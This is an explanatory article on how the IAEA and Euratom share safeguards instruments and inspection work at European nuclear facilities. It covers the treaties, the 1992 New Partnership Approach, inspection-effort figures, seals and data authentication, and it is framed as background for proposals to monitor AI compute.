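# Joint-use safeguards equipment shared by the IAEA and Euratom, and what it offers for monitoring AI compute

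## Why two inspectorates verify the same European facilities

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which an outside body verifies that nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, stays in its declared peaceful use. In most of the world, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does this work alone. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, also runs its own inspectorate under the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), and many facilities receive inspectors from both.

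The two inspectorates share some of their instruments, known as joint-use equipment, including cameras, seals, radiation sensors and the links that carry data to headquarters. Proposals to monitor AI compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, also have to explain how several parties could rely on one instrument when none of them wants to trust the others.

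### Two treaties over one building

Euratom is the older system. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed its treaty on 25 March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains its origins in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The United States was then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material and would export it only on condition that it remained civilian and traceable. Governments also saw a common inspectorate as a way to keep Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

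Under Article 77 of the treaty, the Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared, and that Euratom's supply and safeguards commitments to other countries and international organisations are kept. Anyone who sets up or operates an installation must declare its basic technical characteristics (Article 78) and keep records that permit an account of the material in it (Article 79). Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need (Article 81). If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. The Commission can issue a directive to a member state and take that state directly to the Court (Article 82), and it can impose sanctions on the company or institution that runs the facility (Article 83). The detailed reporting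 rules are in a regulation whose latest version took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

The IAEA's authority to inspect the same facilities comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, under an agreement it may conclude alone or together with other states. According to Mildenstein, the Community's members proposed the option of a joint agreement because they wanted to preserve the Euratom system.

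On 5 April 1973 seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed a single agreement in Brussels, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany...* (1973). Specialists call it INFCIRC/193, after its circular number. Its Protocol, an integral part of the agreement, governs how the two inspectorates co-ordinate. The agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977, according to the recitals of the current Euratom regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It now covers the EU's non-nuclear-weapon members.

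Governments in Asia or Africa have no seat in the EU's institutions and little reason to rely on Euratom's findings alone, since Euratom belongs to the states it inspects. The preamble to INFCIRC/193 therefore gives the IAEA the responsibility to "assure the international community" that effective safeguards are in place. But the IAEA cannot replace Euratom, because it has no power to license an operator's processes or punish an operator.

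The two inspectorates also check for somewhat different things. The Commission checks that operators use nuclear material as they declared, whatever the declared use is, so an operator could break Euratom's rules without anyone intending to make a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect, in time, the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of detection.

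The IAEA has a far wider reach than Euratom, covering 190 states in 2024 (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The table compares the two and is based mostly on Mildenstein's comparison.

| | Euratom (European Commission) | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it supervises | Mainly operators of civil installations in EU member states | Mainly states, 190 of them in 2024 |
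| Legal basis | Euratom Treaty, Articles 77 to 83, which apply as law in every member state | NPT, Article III, and agreements under it; for the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, INFCIRC/193 and its Protocol |
| Sanctions | On operators: warning, withdrawal of special benefits, placing under administration, withdrawal of material. Against states: directive, then the Court of Justice | None on operators. Its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and cut assistance; the IAEA can suspend membership rights |
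| France, a nuclear-weapon state | All civil material; defence material exempt | Only certain civil installations, under a voluntary agreement |
| Undeclared material | Not a routine aim; legal reach open to argument | Yes, with wider access and environmental sampling under the Additional Protocol of 2004 |

France shows how much the two inspectorates' coverage differs. The Euratom Treaty does not distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons, and it exempts only material in or intended for military use. Euratom has a substantial presence in France. A brochure from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, lists an on-site laboratory at the La Hague reprocessing plant that works for Euratom safeguards. The IAEA is in France by invitation, under an agreement that a draft regulation from the Council of the European Union dates to 12 September 1981.

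The IAEA is better placed than Euratom to find undeclared material. Under INFCIRC/193, inspectors check whether declarations of nuclear material match what is physically there. The Additional Protocol, in force in the EU since 30 April 2004, extended IAEA inspections to undeclared material. It gives IAEA inspectors "complementary access" to any place on a nuclear site and certain locations beyond it, sometimes at less than two hours' notice. They may also take environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work. Euratom does not routinely use such methods. Mildenstein sees strong arguments that the Euratom Treaty would permit a search for undeclared material, but finds it equally plausible that it would not, since the treaty was not designed as a non-proliferation instrument.

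### The warning of 2021

In *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021), the European Commission formally warned Portugal's national nuclear research centre at the Instituto Superior Técnico for two infringements. The centre had not supplied a correct and complete declaration of its basic technical characteristics in time, and it had failed to maintain an accounting system capable of reporting its complete inventory. It had three months to report what it had done to correct this.

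The published summary of the decision does not mention the IAEA. The account of the IAEA's role comes from Mildenstein, a well-placed Commission lawyer. She writes that IAEA inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear material in a member state through complementary access. The IAEA passed on the information but took no enforcement measures against the state, and the Commission then issued the warning. She cites the 2021 decision as the published outcome and adds that the details of the case remain unpublished, so the link between the IAEA's discovery and the decision rests on her account alone.

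She doubts that the case amounts to diversion. The operator had reported the material as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, so it was no longer in the accounts when it was found in poor storage on the site. Inspection from the books is arguably bad at catching this kind of lapse, because there is no entry to check. The IAEA had the access to find the material, but its agreement binds Portugal and Euratom and gives it no sanction against a research centre, whereas the Commission could address the centre directly.

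A warning is the mildest of the four sanctions, and the Commission rarely goes further. Mildenstein lists eight earlier sanction decisions between 1990 and 2006, seven of which were warnings. In the other, in 1990, the Commission placed the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration.

### Independent measurements and no unnecessary duplication

Two inspectorates in one plant can easily duplicate each other's work. The drafters of INFCIRC/193 foresaw this and included two duties that are in tension. Article 3 requires the IAEA's verification to include "independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency", while under Article 4 the IAEA, Euratom and the states "shall avoid unnecessary duplication of safeguards activities".

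For each accounting zone in a facility, called a material balance area, the IAEA must state how much material is unaccounted for over a period and how accurate that figure is. Suppose a zone starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. The books should show 1,050 kg. If the physical count comes to 1,049 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for, and the IAEA must judge whether measurement error can explain it. All of these figures start as the operator's claims. Operators report to the Commission, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports of inventory changes, so the IAEA's starting figures come through Euratom.

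The Protocol limits duplication largely by requiring IAEA inspectors to observe Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve the IAEA's aims. IAEA inspectors may act on their own in ways specified in advance, or when an essential and urgent need arises that could not have been foreseen. The IAEA's samples normally come from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom's, and the two inspectorates take them together. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from inspections the IAEA attended and its inspection reports from the others.

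The agreement also caps the IAEA's routine inspection time. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling in inspector-days per year is

30 × √E,

where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, simply its weight in kilograms). A plant with 400 kg of plutonium may therefore receive up to 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days. Four times as much plutonium only doubles the allowance. A reactor's ceiling is a sixth of a 300-day inspector-year, or 50 days. These are upper limits, and within them the IAEA must take account of the effort that Euratom is already making. With people rationed in this way, instruments that record between visits become valuable.

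The safeguards agreement lets the IAEA use its own equipment for independent measurement and surveillance, and install that equipment or apply its own seals where the detailed implementing documents provide for this. Under Article 88, if inspectors need equipment already available in a state, the state and Euratom must help them use it. Neither provision settles when a measurement on somebody else's instrument still counts as independent, which the IAEA later addressed with its conditions for sharing an instrument. The early arrangements, in which IAEA inspectors observed or joined Euratom teams, led to systematic duplication, and in 1992 the two bodies replaced them with the New Partnership Approach.

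### Declarations, seals, signatures and encryption

A *declaration* is the operator's formal statement of what material or activity is present. It works like a customs form, which commits the traveller to a version of the facts that an officer can choose to check by opening the suitcase. A nuclear plant's declaration includes a description of the installation, the accounting records and the list of physical stock.

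An *independent conclusion* is a finding that an inspectorate can defend on evidence it has itself verified. A doctor giving a second opinion can use an X-ray taken at another hospital, as long as she examines it herself and makes sure that it shows the right patient on the right day. If she reads only the first doctor's letter, her opinion isn't independent. Similarly, two inspectorates can use one camera and reach independent conclusions, provided that each can check the image and neither has to rely on the other's reading of it.

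Inspectors put *seals* on containers, doors and cabinets to show whether anyone has opened them. Many electricity meters have one, a numbered tag through the cover that a householder cannot remove without breaking it. A seal does not stop a determined person from opening the door, and it is useful only if somebody later examines it and can tell the original from a copy.

A *tamper-indicating enclosure* is a housing that shows evidence of a break-in at any point, not only at its closure. A blister pack of tablets works this way, since opening it through either the foil or the plastic leaves a visible tear. An inspectorate needs the same property in the box around a camera or sensor, because an intruder might leave the sealed lid alone and drill through the back.

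*Data authentication* is a cryptographic check that data came from a given sensor at a given time and that nobody has changed it since. For example, when a customer pays with a chip card, the card computes a short code from the amount, the date and a secret key inside the chip, and the bank can refuse the payment if the amount it receives does not match the code.

*Encryption* scrambles data so that only holders of the right key can read it, like a diary written in a private code. Neither encryption nor authentication provides the other, though the two use related mathematics and people often speak of "secure" data as if one implied the other.

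Signing data lets inspectors detect changes to it but doesn't keep it secret. A sensor can hold a private key that never leaves it, while the inspectors hold a matching public key. For each reading, such as "sensor 7, 14:00, 42 counts per second", the sensor computes a short fingerprint of the message and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. It sends the message and signature together, and an inspector uses the public key to test whether they match. If someone changes 42 to 43 on the way, the fingerprint changes and the test fails. But the message is sent unencrypted, so anyone with access to the cable can read it.

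Encryption alone hides a reading but does not stop an intruder from changing it. Imagine a cipher that adds a secret digit to each digit of a reading and drops any carried ten. If the reading is 42 and the key is 75, the sensor sends 17, because 4 + 7 gives 11, which becomes 1, and 2 + 5 gives 7. An intruder who knows neither the reading nor the key can add 1 to the first digit and pass on 27. The inspector then subtracts the key and gets 52, which is plausible but false. Many real ciphers combine message and key bit by bit in much the same way, and they are open to the same attack unless the designer adds authentication. Forgery is even easier with public-key encryption, because anyone who has the public key can encrypt an invented reading.

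Designers who need both secrecy and authenticity use both encryption and authentication, and they can give the keys to different people, so that one party can read the data and another can only confirm that it is genuine. The type of authentication also matters. A chip card and its bank share one secret, so the bank could in principle forge a valid code, though this does little harm in a shop. If two inspectorates shared one secret for a sensor, either could forge data that the other would accept. If a private key is instead locked in the sensor and each headquarters holds the public key, both can check the data without being able to forge it.

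A signature does not reveal tampering that happened before the device signed the data. If someone places a photograph in front of a camera, the camera will sign the image of the photograph, and the check in Vienna or Luxembourg will succeed. A tamper-indicating enclosure therefore has to cover the path from the sensing element to the point where the device signs, and seals and surveillance have to protect the scene in front of the camera.

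### Two kinds of sharing

When two inspectorates share an instrument, neither has an obvious motive to deceive the other about the operator. The risk is that one comes to rely on the other's reports instead of verifying for itself. The safeguards agreement INFCIRC/193 requires the IAEA to verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", so Euratom is both the IAEA's colleague in the plant and, formally, part of what the IAEA checks. When the IAEA decides how much to inspect, it must also consider how far the operators are functionally independent of Euratom's system. Each inspectorate therefore needs the original data and its own means of testing them. Secrecy between the two matters less because both are entitled to most of the same information, though the IAEA has a strict duty to protect commercial secrets from everyone else.

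When an inspectorate shares equipment with the operator, it is sharing with the party it inspects. The operator controls the building, the power supply and often the staff who maintain the instruments, and it may have something to hide. Sharing can still make sense because plants already weigh, count and measure their material for their own purposes, and a second set of instruments costs money and takes up space. INFCIRC/193 allows a good deal of this. Inspectors may observe the plant's measurements, verify that its instruments work and are properly calibrated, and ask for extra measurements, but they may not operate the facility themselves. If an inspectorate takes a copy of the operator's signal, it has to authenticate the data as close to the sensor as it can, before the signal passes through equipment that the operator could alter.

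An operator may have a good reason to want the inspectors' readings, such as running its process or spotting a fault. From some of those readings, it could also learn when a camera had failed and how long nobody had been watching. Between inspectorates, this is routine maintenance information. If the operator is connected to the same line, the inspectorates have to decide which data it may see and how soon, and encrypt the rest.

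## The 1992 New Partnership Approach

Before 1992 the IAEA and Euratom inspected plants together under one of two arrangements, depending on the material on site. At sites handling natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, they used *observation*, in which Euratom inspectors did the work and IAEA inspectors watched. At enrichment plants, and at sites holding unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors from both bodies worked as a *joint team*. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, so these sites needed the most inspection.

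Observing Euratom's work instead of repeating it was less economical for the IAEA than it looked. Mildenstein explains in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that the IAEA sent as many observers as there were Euratom inspectors to follow, and an observer needs as much travel and time on site as an inspector. Joint teams had the same result and took more effort.

*Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by Thorstensen and Chitumbo of the IAEA's safeguards department, measures inspection effort in person-days, where one person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours. Fuel fabrication plants took 60% of the inspection effort under the safeguards agreement. The IAEA was spending 650 and 400 person-days a year in joint teams at two plants that made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which blends plutonium with uranium, and 450 at a plant that made ordinary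 uranium fuel, where its inspectors were only observing. The article rightly calls these extreme cases, since 650 person-days is more than two years of work for one inspector, not counting Euratom's effort at the same plant.

Laboratories duplicated work as well. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assumed that Euratom took at least as many and that about half of the total would have been enough. The two bodies also ran separate research programmes, and each was developing its own video surveillance system.

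In September 1991 the two bodies' co-ordinating committee set up a working group to look for improvements. The group concluded that IAEA inspection in the EU involved heavy duplication and took far more inspectors than the IAEA used elsewhere, and it recommended ending both arrangements. On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, and the European energy commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, met in Brussels and signed the New Partnership Approach. According to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal*, the 1992 changes were meant to let the IAEA put more resources into regions with weaker arrangements. Thorstensen and Chitumbo reported that some of the savings went to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

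### One job, one person

The agreement's central principle is "one job, one person". An annual stock check at a fuel plant involves weighing containers, checking seals, taking samples and auditing the books. Before the agreement, two inspectors in a joint team might both record the same weight from the same scale. Under the new principle, one weighs while the other audits, and both inspectorates use both results. Inspectors in joint teams had often divided tasks this way informally, and the 1992 agreement made it the rule.

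Because each inspectorate still has to reach its own independent conclusion, the agreement adds quality control. One simple form such a check could take is for a second inspector to repeat a few of the first inspector's measurements, chosen at random. If *m* of *n* records are wrong and the second inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one wrong record is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

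where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose there are 50 records and the second inspector repeats 5. If 10 records are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%, and over four such inspections it rises to about 99%. If only one record is wrong, the chance at a single inspection is 10%. Spot checks of this size would expose a careless or dishonest colleague fairly quickly, but they would usually miss a single slip.

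In June 1992, Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors that he expected member states to accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed and be able to draw its own conclusions. The two bodies also kept their common work under INFCIRC/193 separate from Euratom's work under its own treaty, and each retained the right to decide which activities it needed for its own assurance.

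The other terms cut costs associated with inspections. The IAEA and Euratom agreed to share laboratory capacity so that they could take, transport and analyse fewer samples. They agreed to co-operate on research and inspector training to develop common products and procedures, and later arranged to buy hardware and software together. They also agreed to use the same instruments and methods, and to replace inspectors' physical presence with equipment as far as possible.

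One-job-one-person saved travel, but it also depends on shared equipment that both bodies can trust, at least where only one of them sends an inspector. If a Euratom inspector visits a plant alone, the IAEA needs a recording it can examine for itself, because a written report from Euratom would not meet Blix's condition.

Putting the agreement into practice took several years. A technical group began working out the details in July 1992. In November 1993 a British minister told Parliament that negotiations on the approach were continuing and that the United Kingdom would keep urging its full implementation (Hansard, 1993). In 1995 the IAEA and Euratom had yet to bring some types of facility under the approach. Thorstensen and Chitumbo listed 129 facilities that it covered, including 46 research reactors and critical assemblies, and another 128 locations outside facilities that held nuclear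 material.

### The same visit to a reactor

Forty of those facilities were light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, running without MOX fuel. Before 1992 they fell under observation because their fresh fuel was low-enriched uranium. Another six used MOX, which brought unirradiated plutonium onto the site, so they met the criterion for a joint team. Both inspectorates sent inspectors to both groups of reactors.

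Routine interim inspections take place between the annual stock checks. Their purpose is timeliness, meaning that inspectors should discover missing fuel soon enough for governments to act. When a joint team inspects a MOX-fuelled reactor, for example, a Euratom inspector and an IAEA inspector might arrive on the same day. Together they would compare the operator's records with its reports, examine the seals and attend to the surveillance camera that monitors the spent-fuel pond. The visit would use two person-days, and the operator would have to accommodate two inspectorates that may want different things.

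Thorstensen and Chitumbo described a new scheme for reactors without MOX, with one full stock check a year, three interim inspections at quarterly intervals, and further visits when the operator ships spent fuel. One inspector from either body can carry out an interim inspection for both, or the two can share these visits equally. If Euratom carries out the inspection, its inspector does the same checks alone and replaces the sealed surveillance unit. A location device on the unit gives the IAEA evidence of where the inspector installed and removed it. Reviewers from both bodies then go through the recordings together in Luxembourg.

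As an illustration, if each reactor had three one-day interim visits a year under both the old regime and the new scheme, the visits would take six person-days under the old regime, three each from the IAEA and Euratom. Under the new scheme they would take three in total, and the IAEA would supply an average of one and a half if the two bodies split the work equally. Across forty reactors, the IAEA's share would fall from 120 person-days a year to 60.

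This scheme is weakest when the Euratom inspector handles the unit with no IAEA colleague present. The location device helps to show where the unit was, but not whether anyone interfered with it. To detect interference, the IAEA needs a housing that reveals tampering, and in 1995 the two bodies were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of their systems. They were also still gaining experience with the scheme at selected reactors before applying it everywhere.

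### What the inspection figures can show

Thorstensen and Chitumbo's figures for before and after the reform count IAEA inspectors only.

| Facility | Earlier arrangement | IAEA person-days a year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium fuel plant, Germany | Observation | 450 | 65 |
| MOX fuel plant, not fully operating by 1995 | Joint team | About 650 | 330 |
| Second MOX fuel plant | Joint team | About 410 (1990–91) | 290 in 1993 |
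| All IAEA inspection in the states concerned | Both | About 3,000 (1990–91) | About 1,200 |

The savings came from different changes at each plant. At the German plant, the IAEA largely limited its visits to those its own criteria required, and sent one inspector to each interim inspection. The arrangements for plants of this type set one stock check and no more than five interim inspections a year. At the first MOX plant, the inspectorates stopped using a labour-intensive scheme for tracking and balancing individual fuel mixes. At the second, the IAEA normally sent one inspector to interim inspections. The inspectorates also planned to stop keeping inspectors at one MOX plant continuously, and to rely instead on equipment and four or five days of inspection a month. They expected the plant's total to fall from about 410 person-days to 150.

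The overall fall of 60% is the least reliable figure because it also reflects the closure of two large facilities. The three plants in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days that the IAEA saved. Of these, 320 came from the MOX plant that was no longer fully operating, where some of the reduction might have happened anyway. That leaves about 500 person-days, or 28% of the total, at the two named plants with no reported drop in activity. The reform probably saved more than this, since it also covered reactors and stores, but the published figures do not separate its effect from that of the closures.

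The person-day is also a narrow measure because it counts only time in the plant. It leaves out the hours that reviewers spend on recordings in Luxembourg, the cost of the cameras, and Euratom's effort, which was large. A ministerial answer in Hansard's *nuclear safety* entry put Euratom's verification work in the United Kingdom at almost 2,500 days in 1992. The reform did not govern that work, because the United Kingdom was a nuclear-weapon state outside the agreement, but those days nearly equalled the IAEA's entire effort under the agreement before the reform.

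The figures are good evidence that the inspectorates could remove a great deal of duplicated attendance, but they don't measure whether inspectors would still have caught a diversion with the remaining visits and instruments. The 86% cut at the German plant is consistent with enormous waste beforehand, which was Thorstensen and Chitumbo's explanation, but it is also consistent with weaker verification. Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the IAEA, which had made the reform, so their assurance that it still met its safeguards criteria was the agency's judgement of its own work. Euratom had taken part in the review that condemned the old arrangements and had just as much reason to want the new ones to succeed.

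Operators also benefited, because they spent less time escorting inspectors and no longer had to satisfy two sets of demands. In return, they had to send the inspectorates precise information in advance about production, shipments and receipts, so that one visit could serve both bodies. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the IAEA could extend parts of the approach to other regions if its partner had the necessary technical capabilities. Few partners elsewhere could have matched Euratom, which had more than thirty years of experience, laboratories, a seal-checking service and a station for reviewing surveillance.

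### The documents that run the partnership

The safeguards agreement leaves most practical details to *subsidiary arrangements*. Article 39 requires the Community and the IAEA to make these arrangements, which set out how they will apply the agreement's procedures. They have a general part and a *facility attachment* for each facility. Each attachment sets how often routine inspections take place and lists the strategic points, the places in the plant that IAEA inspectors may enter during those inspections. The IAEA's Board does not normally need to approve these documents, and they cannot change the agreement itself.

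The New Partnership Approach added *partnership-approach papers*, which set out the shared inspection and support activities. An annex to the general part of the subsidiary arrangements lists them. The papers are much easier to revise than a facility attachment, which helps when the inspectorates change a camera or a measuring method.

A Liaison Committee, established by Article 25 of the Protocol, supervises all of this. It meets once a year at a high level and more often at a lower level, and technical working groups support it. The 1992 agreement called for a review of the committee's role, and the IAEA and Euratom settled its new working arrangements on 26 November 1993. Mildenstein writes that the lower-level committee reviews, updates and approves the partnership-approach papers, although she says in a footnote that the higher-level committee approves them.

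Mildenstein argues that a facility attachment should prevail if it conflicts with a partnership-approach paper. The attachment has legal force because it belongs to the subsidiary arrangements, while she regards the paper as a working document. For example, a paper might call for a shared monitor in a room that the attachment does not list as a strategic point. On her reading, the paper could not give IAEA inspectors the right to enter that room during routine inspections, so the two bodies would have to amend the attachment. She knows of no actual discrepancy so far.

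No court can rule on a serious disagreement about the agreement itself. The agreement provides for an arbitration panel, but no dispute under any IAEA safeguards agreement has ever reached one. The inspectorates have to negotiate, largely through the Liaison Committee, and some of their differences have lasted for years.

### Whether the IAEA may do a shared job alone

If one inspector can do a job for both bodies, that inspector might come from the IAEA, with nobody from Euratom in the plant. The 1995 scheme for reactors seems to allow this, since either body could supply the inspector for an interim visit. One argument for it is that if the IAEA can accept evidence from a visit Euratom makes alone, Euratom ought to be able to accept evidence from an IAEA visit. Another is that the agreement gives the IAEA both a right and a duty to apply safeguards, and requires its verification to include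 independent measurements.

The case for Euratom starts from the Protocol's preference for observation. Under Article 14, IAEA inspections normally take place at the same time as Euratom's, and under Article 15 the Community sets the general schedule in co-operation with the IAEA. The case is also practical, because Euratom has to satisfy its own treaty whatever the IAEA does. If it could not rely on what an IAEA inspector did alone, it would have to send its own inspector later, and the two would again be duplicating work.

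Mildenstein considers attempts to apply one-job-one-person fully without Euratom's involvement legally complex and advises caution. She cites *Beyond NPA and toward Integrated Safeguards in Countries of the European Union*, a 2007 paper by Murakami and colleagues published by the IAEA. As a legal officer of the Commission, she can be expected to give weight to the Community's role, but the wording of the Protocol supports her. Practice has nevertheless moved somewhat towards the IAEA's position. In its safeguards report for 2020 and 2021, the Commission acknowledged that IAEA inspectors had carried out some unannounced inspections alone, without notifying the Commission beforehand.

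Euratom argues more generally that the IAEA should make greater use of the regional system. Piotr Szymanski, then the Commission's director for nuclear safeguards, made this case at a forum in Vienna (IAEA 2011). He argued that a regional inspectorate saves money for international safeguards by sharing resources, and suggested that the IAEA should take Euratom's supranational status and unusually wide powers into account when deciding how far to use Euratom's findings. This is a good argument for relying on Euratom's competence, but it does less to reassure governments outside Europe.

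### Short notice and integrated safeguards

The quarterly inspections of the early 1990s were predictable, so the inspectorates could share them easily by agreeing months ahead whose turn it was. The operator could also predict them, and could in principle plan a diversion around them.

The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA wider information and access after 2004. Once the IAEA has concluded that a state has neither diverted declared material nor hidden undeclared activities, it can apply *integrated safeguards*, a combination of all its measures that should achieve the same assurance with less routine inspection. Random inspections, at short notice or none, replace some scheduled ones. An operator who cannot predict when inspectors will arrive faces a risk of detection even if they come less often.

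The IAEA and Euratom did not agree on how to apply integrated safeguards across the EU until 2010, almost six years after the Additional Protocol entered into force. According to the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010), the arrangements covered every non-nuclear-weapon state in the Union with significant nuclear activities.

Short-notice visits remain difficult for Euratom. It has to take part in one type, the short-notice random inspection, with only 24 to 48 hours' notice from the IAEA. Euratom keeps inspectors on standby for these inspections, and Mildenstein notes that the system works only if the IAEA supplies further information. One Euratom inspector told her that integrated safeguards have reduced the number of quarterly visits but made Euratom's planning harder. One inspector's account is weak evidence for the scale of the problem, though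 the short notice alone makes the problem plausible.

Euratom counted 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them at the IAEA's request and together with its inspectors. Euratom's own treaty does not require notice, so the dispute is about the IAEA's right to arrive at short notice or unannounced under an agreement that also obliges it to minimise practical difficulties for the Community, the state and the operator. More warning from the IAEA makes it easier for Euratom to share the work, but also gives the plant more time to find out. Mildenstein's 2026 analysis still lists the matter among the causes of legal and practical uncertainty.

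### Facilities or whole states

Under the *state-level concept*, the IAEA moves further from the 1992 arrangement. It plans its inspections around an assessment of each state as a whole, including factors specific to it, and writes a *state-level approach* for each one. The partnership-approach papers instead cover types of facility, so similar reactors in different member states get much the same treatment.

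The IAEA has a reasonable case for the change. A state with an excellent record and a small nuclear industry may need less routine attention than one where questions remain, and a uniform schedule wastes inspectors' time on the first. The concept gives the IAEA no new legal powers, since the agency may use only the measures already in a state's agreements. Some governments still worried about its legal basis and feared it might lead to discrimination.

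Another problem for the Commission is that the IAEA applies the concept in principle bilaterally, with each state, even though the EU's members have transferred authority over safeguards to the Community. The Additional Protocol had already weakened the Community's position by dividing up the duty to supply information. States report on matters such as fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the Community reports on uranium mines, and they share responsibility for describing the buildings on nuclear sites. Representatives of member states now also sit on the Liaison Committee. Mildenstein describes the Community's role in this area as little more than an information broker, although some states have delegated part of their reporting to it.

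A state-level approach is an internal IAEA document, whereas the IAEA and Euratom jointly agree the papers that govern their partnership. If the IAEA cut interim visits in one country and kept them in another, the two bodies could lose their common schedule at some plants even though neither had amended those papers.

Mildenstein does not think the state-level concept makes the 1992 approach obsolete. The state-level concept looks at the state as a whole, which lies outside the Community's competence, while the 1992 approach governs inspections at facilities, which the IAEA could hardly carry out effectively under INFCIRC/193 without the Community. But she expects the two bodies will have to revise some of their partnership arrangements, and she wants the Commission to check that different treatment of member states does not become discrimination.

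## The IAEA's conditions for sharing an instrument

When the IAEA and Euratom agreed in 1992 to use the same instruments, the IAEA still had to decide which shared instruments could support its own conclusions. Its conditions apply to any partner, whether a regional body such as Euratom, a national authority or a plant operator. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines *joint-use equipment* as safeguards equipment that the IAEA has authorised for possible use together with such a partner. The authorisation covers a particular case of sharing, so approving a camera for the IAEA's own use does not authorise sharing it. The *Joint Use Arrangement* is the set of documents describing that case, including the procedures for the equipment and any extra measures that keep the IAEA's conclusions independent.

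*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explains the conditions in detail. It is a workshop presentation, not a set of rules, by Keith Tolk of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and M. Zendel of the IAEA. Later IAEA publications are consistent with it but much less specific. A guide that helps states prepare for inspections (IAEA, 2014) has a short section on joint use, and the 2022 glossary gives definitions. Neither the guide nor the glossary has legal status, so the terms that matter for a given instrument are those in its own arrangement.

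### The case for sharing and the case against

In a highly automated plant, nuclear material moves through closed process areas where an inspector with a portable detector can do little, so the IAEA needs sensors built into the process. These are often expensive. Tolk and Zendel describe sharing as the only viable way to meet the IAEA's goals for effectiveness and efficiency in such plants. Ten years later, in another Sandia paper, *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) added that the IAEA's workload was growing faster than its budget.

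A shared instrument may give the IAEA data it could not get with its own equipment. The parties can divide the costs of buying, running and maintaining it, the operator has fewer devices to accommodate, and inspectors and technicians spend less time near radiation. The IAEA also has a legal reason to share, because its model safeguards agreement requires it to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication, much as INFCIRC/193 does for Euratom.

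The main objection concerns independence. In 1969 the IAEA carried out its first inspections of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, recall that the inspectors mostly watched the operator's measurements and wrote down "independent" readings from the operator's instruments. This would catch a copying error, but not an instrument that somebody had set to read low. They concluded from West Valley that the IAEA needed more verification measurements of its own.

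Tolk and Zendel list further drawbacks. It may be hard to ensure that data from a shared instrument are genuine. A state or operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs, or can see its data directly, may be able to defeat it more easily. The protective measures may also cost more than the sharing saves.

Sharing an instrument saves money only if securing it for joint use costs less than buying a second one. In a hypothetical case, sharing a €200,000 instrument would save money if the extra protection cost €150,000, but not if it cost €250,000. In its 2014 guide, the IAEA similarly asks that the cost of authentication not exceed the expected savings. A shared instrument that fails this test could still be worthwhile in a room with space for only one detector, or where installing another would expose technicians to a large dose of radiation.

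The partner also bears burdens that aren't included in the price of the equipment. Tolk and Merkle point out in *The impact of safeguards authentication measures on the facility operator* that authentication requires IAEA staff to have direct access to the equipment and severely limits the operator's access, which can disrupt the plant.

### An adversary with the resources of a state

The conditions are easier to understand given the opponent the IAEA plans for, which Tolk and Zendel call the "National Level Threat". This opponent knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private cryptographic keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, and it has a state's computing power, skilled specialists and factories. It can make exact counterfeits of enclosures and has plenty of time at the site.

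This rules out any protection that depends on keeping the design secret. Cryptographers work on the same assumption, because designs leak and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. If the IAEA already assumes that the adversary knows how the instrument performs, telling a partner about its performance should not weaken a well-designed system, which answers one of the listed objections to sharing. Sharing can still add access to the equipment and its data, and most of the conditions deal with these.

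The adversary can also reach anything outside the sealed tamper-indicating enclosures, including the cables, so the instrument must authenticate its data before sending them out. The adversary can copy a damaged box exactly, so inspectors need something on the original that is hard to reproduce. The IAEA's passive seals, which have no electronics, carry unique markings for this purpose, while its active seals rely on cryptography.

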